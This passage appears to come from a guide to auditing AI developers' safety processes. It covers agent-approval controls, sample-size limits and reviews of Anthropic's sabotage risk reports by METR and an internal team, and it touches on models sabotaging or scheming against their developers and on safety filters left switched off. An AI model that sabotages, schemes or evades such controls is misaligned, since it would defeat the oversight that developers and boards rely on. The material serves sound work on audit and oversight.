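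The reviewers gave the rating "No material issues noted", the best of four. They considered the spending estimates reasonable but could not check their accuracy because the actual figures would not arrive until later in the year. They also found that some regional departments had funded an increase for one country by cutting spending on another in the same region, without considering where in the world the need was greatest.

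Managers had already dealt with that problem, as their own central review had caught the regional trades and reversed them. The inspector general suggested better guidance to prevent such trades, and fuller reports to the board about gaps in the data. But the suggestions were only steps that managers "could consider", with no owners or deadlines, and the published report records no commitment to adopt them.

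The reviewers finished in eight weeks, compared with 29 for a typical audit, according to the Global Fund Office of the Inspector General's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Some of the time in a standard audit goes to safeguards, such as the several rounds of comments and the panel that compares ratings for consistency in the Office's description of the audit stages.

The report appeared on 4 September, about two months after countries had learned their new budgets. Until then, managers benefited from informal feedback, but the board had no published conclusion. An AI developer's board would need the conclusion before the decision. It should also be wary of exclusions like that of the formula, which meant the reviewers could find the process well designed without judging its most important choice. Auditors at a developer would do the same if they checked that staff applied a risk threshold consistently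 but not whether the threshold was in the right place.

The report's wording could also confuse readers. It describes the assurance as limited, but a panel on the same page offers "reasonable assurance in a fast-moving setting".

Countries next revised their grants to fit the smaller budgets, and the inspector general gave advice on this step while managers were still designing the process. The Global Fund Office of the Inspector General's *Operational Progress Report* (2026) states that the design was sound and that managers "duly considered" the advice, but there is no published report on the advice itself. The office later reviewed how the process had worked in Mozambique. In *Implementation of the Grant Revision process of GC7 grants for Mozambique* (2026), it declined to give an opinion on the design because it had advised on it earlier. This was the right decision, but it left the board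 without a published independent opinion on a design that affected billions of dollars.

A good design rating is also weak evidence of what staff will do. The Global Fund Office of the Inspector General (2026) audited how the Fund buys goods and services for itself, and rated the design of the process "Effective" but its operation "Needs Significant Improvement".

### Three faults in the risk review

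By the third week of February, the auditors in the example have found three faults in the draft. They noticed the first while following the case about the code library. The policy requires someone outside the research team to approve each agent, and it names the launch manager as the approver. This meets the wording of the rule, but the launch manager's job is to get the model released by 31 May, and the agents' tests are part of preparing for that release.

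The Friday evening exercise showed the second fault, which was that the process had no rule for urgent cases. The third appeared in the replay, when two approvers reached opposite decisions on the same form. The auditors could not find out why, because both approvers had left the box for reasons empty, which the software allowed.

Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting a finding with a risk rating, its impact, a recommendation, management's response and an owner. The table adds the criterion, because without one managers can dismiss a finding as the auditor's personal taste.

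| | Approval | Urgent cases | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating** | High | High | Medium |
| **Criterion** | Whoever approves an agent should not answer for the launch (adapted from the EU Code) | No agent starts without approval (the head of safety's statement to the board) | Someone who was not there can tell what the approver knew and why they agreed (auditors' own) |
| **Finding** | The launch manager approves every agent | The policy has no rule for urgent requests, and two administrators can switch off the lock alone | Staff can submit a form without reasons or test results |
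| **Impact** | The approver loses time on the launch by refusing, so may accept too much risk | Staff will improvise, and an agent could run with access that nobody has judged | Managers cannot learn from mistakes, and auditors cannot test the approvals later |
| **Recommendation** | Give approval to someone with no responsibility for the launch | Write a rule for urgent cases, and stop any one person from switching off the lock | Make both fields compulsory |
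| **Management's response** | Agrees. A safety manager will approve agents | Agrees about the lock. Needs until April to write the rule, and will allow no exceptions before then | Agrees about reasons. Will link to test results instead of copying them into the form |
| **Owner and deadline** | Chief executive, 26 February | Head of safety, 26 February for the lock and 12 April for the rule | Head of safety, 26 February |

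In their recommendations, the auditors describe what has to change but leave management to name the new approver and draft the urgent rule, so that the auditors do not design the process themselves.

The chief executive owns the first finding because the head of safety cannot take a power away from the launch manager. The response to the second finding, a ban on exceptions, is clear, but people may break the ban if another attack comes on a Friday evening in March. The auditors should note this risk in the report and ask who will be on call until the rule exists.

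They rated the records fault lower because it does not itself let a dangerous agent start. It still has to be fixed before 1 March, because nobody will be able to recover the reasons for decisions made in March, whereas managers can replace a bad approver in April and have better approvals from then on.

### Conditions before use

A condition is a change that management must make before anyone uses the process, whereas a recommendation may have a later deadline. The distinction matters because later deadlines often slip. Managers at the Global Fund completed only 20 percent of agreed actions on time from 2023 to 2025, against a target of 60 percent, according to its Office of the Inspector General. Some actions depended on governments and on work in conflict zones, so a developer should do better, but a safety team preparing for a launch will also have other priorities.

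The VA's health record system shows how a launch can go ahead before reviewers' recommendations are fully carried out. The department halted the rollout in April 2023 after 360 outages, severe slowdowns and other faults at the first five sites, according to MeriTalk. GAO also cites complaints from veterans and clinicians. In January 2026, three months before a planned restart, Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) reported that 32 of the inspector general's recommendations were not fully implemented. The system went live at four Michigan sites in April, and officials called it "real progress" (Nextgov's *VA resumes EHR rollouts at four Michigan medical sites* (2026)).

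Some of the 32 recommendations may have had nothing to do with whether the system was safe to use in Michigan, and the total doesn't show whether that was so. The inspector general's readers would need to know which recommendations had to be complete before a launch and which could wait until after it.

For the risk review, the auditors might set four conditions for use from 1 March:

- The lock accepts approval only from the safety manager or a named stand-in.
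- Switching off the lock takes two people and sends an alert to the head of safety.
- The software rejects a form without reasons or a link to test results.
- The lock accepts an approval only for the model version named on the form.

The auditors can check all four in a morning by trying to break them. They should do this themselves, because a manager's message that the work is finished is not evidence that all four work. They should also tell the safety team about each fault on the day they find it. Their review ends on Friday 26 February and the process starts the following Monday, so the team would have only a weekend to fix any fault it first learned about from the final report.

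A long list of conditions delays the new process. Meanwhile, research teams go on starting agents after an informal chat, which is probably riskier than using an imperfect form. The auditors should therefore require fixes only for faults that would defeat the aim of the review. If one condition is still unmet on 1 March, management could start with agents that can open only test files, and record who accepted the risk.

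Auditors should also state the plan on which their conditions are based. Canada's Auditor General examined Dayforce, the replacement for the Phoenix pay system, before the government moved to it. Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* explains that more than 233,000 pay transactions were still waiting in September 2025, and that their errors could carry over into the new system. In January 2026, after the period the auditors had examined, the department shortened its schedule. In the example, the auditors assumed two or three forms a week and narrow access. If the head of research decides in late February to start twenty agents at once, the conditions no longer match the plan, and the auditors should review the staffing again before any of the agents runs.

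## Testing a process with a short record and stating the conclusion

Once the risk review is in use, the auditors in the example can check what staff actually do with it. The revised version runs ten times before the release, and the auditors' operating test, from 12 April to 17 May, covers seven of those runs.

For this test, a failure is an agent that starts before anyone has approved it, or one that has wider access than its form describes. The auditors write this definition down before they look at any results, as they do with the design criteria.

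### Evidence that people followed the process

Auditors can ask staff what they did, watch them work, inspect the records or repeat the work. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, ranks these methods in that order, from weakest evidence to strongest, and does not accept interviews on their own.

For the risk review, the auditors begin with the server logs, which list every agent that ran, and look for each agent's approval form. If they started from the forms instead, they would miss any agent that had none. They should take the logs directly from the server, because a copy from the research team could leave runs out.

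To repeat an approval, a second qualified person reads the form and the test results as they stood on the day of the approval, without seeing the approver's decision, and decides whether to let the agent start. If the two disagree, the approver may still have been right, but the auditors should find out why they disagreed. Gomez and colleagues suggest another test that suits approvals, which is to look for cases that went ahead despite a recorded but unresolved safety concern.

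An auditor watching an approver work can see whether the approver opens the test results before approving, but most people take more care when an auditor is in the room. Interviews are better for finding shortcuts that leave no record, especially if the auditor asks about the last case someone handled rather than how the process normally works.

In the example, the logs show that agents started on 21 April and 5 May several hours before anyone approved them. The auditors can't tell why from the logs, so they ask the people involved. An administrator says that two colleagues had switched off the software lock for maintenance on both days. The research teams found that they could start their agents and assumed that the approvals had come through. The head of safety received an alert each time and took it for routine maintenance. The auditors would not have known to ask about the early starts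 without the logs, but they might have blamed the research teams if they had relied on the logs alone.

### What restricted access costs

Auditors who cannot see some of the evidence have to claim less. Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four types, which this table applies to the risk review. In each row, the auditor also has all the evidence from the rows above.

| Type of information | In the example | Strongest conclusion available |
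|---|---|---|
| Structural: policies, organisation charts, minutes | The policy that makes a safety manager the approver | Management has made someone responsible |
| Procedural: instructions, system documentation | The form, the approvers' instructions and the lock's specification | The design would work if people and software followed it |
| Operational: interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Completed forms and conversations with approvers | Limited assurance that people follow the process |
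| Technical: logs, settings, test results | Server logs, the lock's settings and the full results of the model's tests | Reasonable assurance about whether approval came before each start |

Gomez and colleagues use the case of Boeing's 737 MAX to illustrate the need for operational information. Audits in that case found that staff had systematically failed to follow written procedures.

Technical information is the most useful for testing and the most dangerous to leak. A developer can share it in a clean room, a closed computer system that lets reviewers read material but not copy it or send it anywhere, and that records everything they do. The developer can also limit how long reviewers have access and how much they can look up. Apollo Research worked under such limits when it tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models for scheming and needed to read their normally hidden reasoning.

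These restrictions can weaken an audit. An auditor who can't take copies of records out of a clean room can't show them to a colleague, so anyone who checks the work needs access too. A cap on searches does little harm if the auditor wants ten particular records, but it could prevent the auditor from searching a year's logs for agents that had no approval.

Suppose the research team gives the auditors only a one-page summary of the model's hacking tests. The auditors can still use the logs to give reasonable assurance about when each approval came. But they cannot tell whether the approvers understood how capable the model was, so they can give at most limited assurance about the approvers' judgement. They should state in their report what they asked for and who withheld it.

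### What ten clean runs can show

Suppose for the moment that nothing had gone wrong. If a process fails on a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* runs in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor can work out how high *p* would have to be before a clean record became surprising, meaning that it would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

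*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 25.9 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but ten runs are too few to show that, because a review that failed a quarter of the time would still produce ten clean runs in about one of every 18 sets of ten.

| Clean runs | When the example would reach them | Upper bound if the tests catch every failure | Upper bound if the tests catch 80% of failures |
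|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17 May, when the operating test ends | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| 10 | 31 May, the release date | 25.9% | 32.4% |
| 26 | Mid-August, during the full audit | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| 30 | 31 May, counting both versions | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| 59 | Late January | 4.95% | 6.2% |

The 9.5 percent figure, which a manager would prefer to quote, is fair only for controls that the 12 April revision did not change. These may include the software's rejection of incomplete forms.

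It takes 59 clean runs to bring the bound below 5 percent. At ten runs every seven weeks, 59 runs would take about 41 weeks, but the first version of this process lasted only six weeks.

The last column allows for failures that the auditors miss. If they catch only 80 percent of failures, ten clean results put a limit of 25.9 percent on the rate of detectable failures, so the limit on the rate of all failures is 25.9 divided by 0.8, or about 32 percent. Getting that below 5 percent would take 74 clean runs, or about a year. To estimate the catch rate, a colleague could plant known errors in copies of the records and count how many the auditors find.

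The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If one team starts ten agents on the same afternoon with the same approver, the results are closer to one independent run than to ten. The formula also assumes that the process and the people who carry it out stay the same, and that future runs will resemble past ones. An approver who handles one or two forms a week in April may be less careful with ten in the week before a launch.

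This method is very unlikely to catch rare, severe failures. If an agent copied the payroll records in one run out of 1,000, ten runs would all be clean 99 percent of the time. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the auditors would need 2,995 clean runs, which would take about 40 years at the present pace.

The count can also mislead if the runs were all easy. If none of the ten research teams asked for access that an approver ought to refuse, the record doesn't show whether approvers would refuse it. The auditors could test this by submitting an invented request for unacceptable access, after telling the chief executive and the board committee but not the approvers. The request should name an agent that doesn't exist, so that a wrong approval does no harm. Ten such requests would take a few weeks, and if the approvers refused all of them, the bound on the rate of wrong approvals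 of such requests would be 25.9 percent.

The record in the example is not clean, since two of the first seven agents started too early. The upper bound on the failure rate is now about 66 percent, the rate at which seven runs would include two or fewer failures only 5 percent of the time. The board can learn little from this figure except that seven runs are very few. Knowing the cause of the two failures is more useful, because the safety team can fix it.

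### Reports on a date and reports on a period

Accountants distinguish claims about a control's design from claims about its operation. When a company pays another firm to run its payroll, for example, an auditor can report on that firm's controls in two ways. A type 1 report covers whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively throughout a period, often six months or a year. Technology companies often show customers a security report called SOC 2, which comes in both types, so a customer who hears that a developer "has SOC 2" should ask which type it is and what dates it covers.

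In the example, the February design review resembles a type 1 report, and the operating test resembles a type 2 report covering an unusually short period. The auditors should state the dates of that period so that readers don't assume it was longer.

A repair can shorten the record further. Suppose that on 10 May the safety team changes the lock so that no agent can start while it is off. American auditors face the same problem when a listed company repairs a financial control late in its year. Under the PCAOB's rules, they can test the new control instead of the old one if it has been in effect long enough for them to assess its design and operation, but the rules do not set a minimum number of days. A control that runs every day may provide enough evidence within weeks, while a quarterly one could take much longer.

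By 17 May the repaired lock has handled only two real runs, which alone would leave an upper bound of 78 percent on its failure rate. Software needs fewer repeated tests than people do, because a program that blocks an unapproved agent today should do so tomorrow unless someone changes it or a situation arises that it was not built for. The auditors can switch the lock off in every way an administrator could, try to start a harmless agent each time, and check that nobody alters the settings afterwards.

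Under the American rules, the auditor's opinion on financial controls applies to the last day of the company's year, so a company can run a faulty control for ten months, repair it and still receive a clean opinion. That is reasonable for accounts, since the company can correct any errors before it publishes the accounts. The same rule would suit an AI developer badly. If an agent copied passwords on 21 April, repairing the faulty control in May would not retrieve them. The developer's auditors should therefore report on the weeks before the repair as well as those after it.

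### How two teams reviewed Anthropic's 2025 risk report

Anthropic has tried out several of these practices in public. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4, the main model studied, was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR each reviewed the work. They were judging an argument about a model rather than auditing a safety process, but like auditors of a new process, they had a short record and depended on the company for evidence.

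Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains that their team had all the information behind the report, checked its facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Bowman calls the team independent, but its members work for Anthropic, and Anthropic has not described them as reporting to the board, so they look more like a second line than an internal audit function.

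METR started on 20 August with a draft that included the passages Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm in writing, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. They next asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let the reviewers approach other staff, but the reviewers had managed only one interview by the time they finished. That employee's account broadly matched the written answers, which is reassuring, but it is only one person's view.

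Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer could have been an honest mistake. METR also acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

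The reviewers rated each main claim separately for the quality of its evidence, the quality of its reasoning and whether they agreed with it. Separate ratings let a reviewer accept a conclusion while criticising the argument for it, so an internal auditor could use them too. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic's revisions, the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues.

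METR's overall wording was less precise. It called the risk of catastrophic sabotage "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later passage. It gave no number for either, so a reader can't tell whether the difference matters.

The exercise also came too late to affect the release of Opus 4, which came out in May. Anthropic (2025) stopped adding evidence on 20 August and finished the report on 26 October. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report for this model, so no decision depended on it. Bowman says the work took about six months, most of it spent talking to hundreds of people to learn who would notice if a model did something strange and what they would do about it. The team also discovered a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the report's nine routes to catastrophe. An ordinary internal audit might have found this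 problem much sooner.

### What changed in later risk reports

For its next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a draft on 11 February 2026 and a revised one on 3 March. METR published a review of each. METR (2026) says the revision led it to drop two significant and six minor issues, and recommends that readers use the earlier review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. A board should also ask for the auditor's review of management's first submission, since a final audit report that shows only the remaining problems can make that submission look better than it was.

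Anthropic also listed facts that had to remain true for its conclusion to cover other models in the near future. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) proposed adding the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because that developer's safeguards might be weaker. The reviewers said they were more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that an auditor reporting before a release would not have.

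In February 2026 Anthropic published its first report under version 3 of its safety framework. Its section on the risk that a model could automate research and development relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

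METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey had been less clear-cut. Five people first gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic contacted them to ask what they meant. Four then changed their answers, and the fifth never answered the question directly. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50% chance", so even a unanimous result would have left a lot of room for doubt. The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low only because of evidence from outside the report, and they called the report's own evidence inadequate. This suggests that auditors who interview staff should record first answers and follow up on reassuring ones as well as worrying ones.

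By the time METR published that review in May, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the reviewers stated that their conclusion did not apply to it.

Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not applied its bioweapon filters to its contractors' exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. But the filters existed and were not running on that traffic, a failure of operation that a review of their design would miss. An auditor might have found it in days by comparing a list of everyone who used the models with a list of the traffic the filters checked.

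Anthropic also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust in April 2026 to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report, with very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They say so at the top, where they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They also disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

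In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, reaches a sharper conclusion about automated research. The reviewers agree that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but think those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

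Readers have less chance to check this. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to keep it from other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An internal auditor could do the same for directors who lack clearance to see some of the evidence.

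These reviews appeared about 14 and 16 weeks after the date they covered. By then, a developer could have its next major model ready for release.

### Writing the conclusion

A poor conclusion for the risk review might read:

> Internal audit has reviewed the agent risk review and is satisfied that it is operating effectively. Management has addressed some minor timing issues.

A director could not tell from this which version the auditors tested or how many runs they saw. "Timing issues" hides two failures of the main control, and the claim that management has addressed them may be no more than management's own word. An auditor worried about claiming too much might write this instead:

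> The process is too new for internal audit to reach a conclusion.

This is safer for the auditor but of no use to the board, because it leaves out what the auditors know. They have examined every run since 12 April, and they found out why two agents started early. A better version would tell the directors both of these things and then set out the limits:

> The board committee can rely on the agent risk review for its decision on the 31 May release only if staff also check each agent's approval by hand until 30 June. This report covers version 2 of the review from 12 April to 17 May, and all seven agents that ran in that time. Internal audit concludes with reasonable assurance that the control requiring approval before an agent starts did not operate effectively between 12 April and 9 May. Two of the five agents in that period started without approval because the lock was off for maintenance.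 The safety team repaired the lock on 10 May. Internal audit tested the repair on 11 May, examined the two agents that ran afterwards, and found nothing to suggest that an agent can still start without approval. This is limited assurance, because the record since the repair is short. A second reviewer repeated all seven approvals and reached the same decisions. This is also limited assurance, because the research team supplied only a summary of the model's hacking tests. No request in this period deserved a refusal, so internal audit does not know whether approvers would refuse a dangerous one. Seven runs also cannot rule out rare failures. These conclusions expire on 30 June, or earlier if anyone changes the lock, the approvers or the questions about access, if another agent starts without approval, or if the model gains new tools.

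The auditors give each conclusion its own level of assurance because the strength of the evidence differs between them. A single grade would either make the repaired lock sound better tested than it is or cast doubt on the finding about the early starts, which the logs firmly establish. The auditors should also explain on the first page that "limited" refers to the amount of evidence.

The draft gives numbers of runs instead of percentages. "Two of the five agents" is easy to understand, but readers could mistake an upper bound of 66 percent for a forecast that most agents will start without approval. The auditors can put the calculation in an appendix for directors who want it.

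The conclusion should expire when the next useful evidence is due. By 30 June the repaired lock should have handled about ten runs, and the auditors can then issue a one-page update without waiting for the full audit in September. If they are too busy to write it, the conclusion still expires, because an expiry date that they extend automatically serves no purpose. Management then has to keep checking approvals by hand or accept the risk openly.

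Someone needs to watch for events that void a conclusion. The safety team will know first if the lock changes, so the chief audit executive should ask the team to report any change the same day. The executive should also set an alert on the lock's settings in case the team forgets.

Managers should see the draft, because they may spot a factual mistake, but a chief audit executive should not accept a veto. The auditors should keep a copy of the draft they sent and a note of every change that managers asked for. METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto its review of the February 2026 report, and said it wanted to limit the company to redactions in future. The developers in a wider trial had no right to approve the industry-level results, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

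### Checking that fixes work

The IIA's standards require auditors to confirm that managers have carried out the actions they agreed to. In the example, the auditors tried to start an agent themselves on 11 May, the day after the repair. They should also be present the next time administrators switch the lock off for maintenance, because the fault appeared under those conditions. In late June, they should check the settings again in case someone has restored the old ones for convenience.

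Some fixes take longer to check. In a sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, routine deletion leaves too little of each conversation in a developer's incident logs for investigators. The recommendation is to keep flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. A manager could show the auditor a new policy the next morning, but to learn whether it works, the auditor would have to wait until a flagged conversation was older than the previous limit and then try to open it. Until then, the list of findings should describe the fix as reported by management but not yet confirmed.

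METR's updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 report dropped one significant issue and one minor one because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text about the survey. METR (2026) disclosed this and promised another review if the published changes materially affected its opinion. This let METR publish without waiting for Anthropic, but an internal auditor who can read the final text should do so before closing the issue.

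A fix can also work as intended without addressing the cause. If the safety team had responded to the two early starts by emailing researchers a reminder, the auditors could have confirmed that everyone received it, but agents could still have started whenever the lock was off. The board committee should therefore receive a list of open findings that shows each finding's cause, owner and age, and whether an auditor has tested the fix. If an agent starts without approval in June, the auditors should reopen the finding and tell the committee, even though the model is already public.
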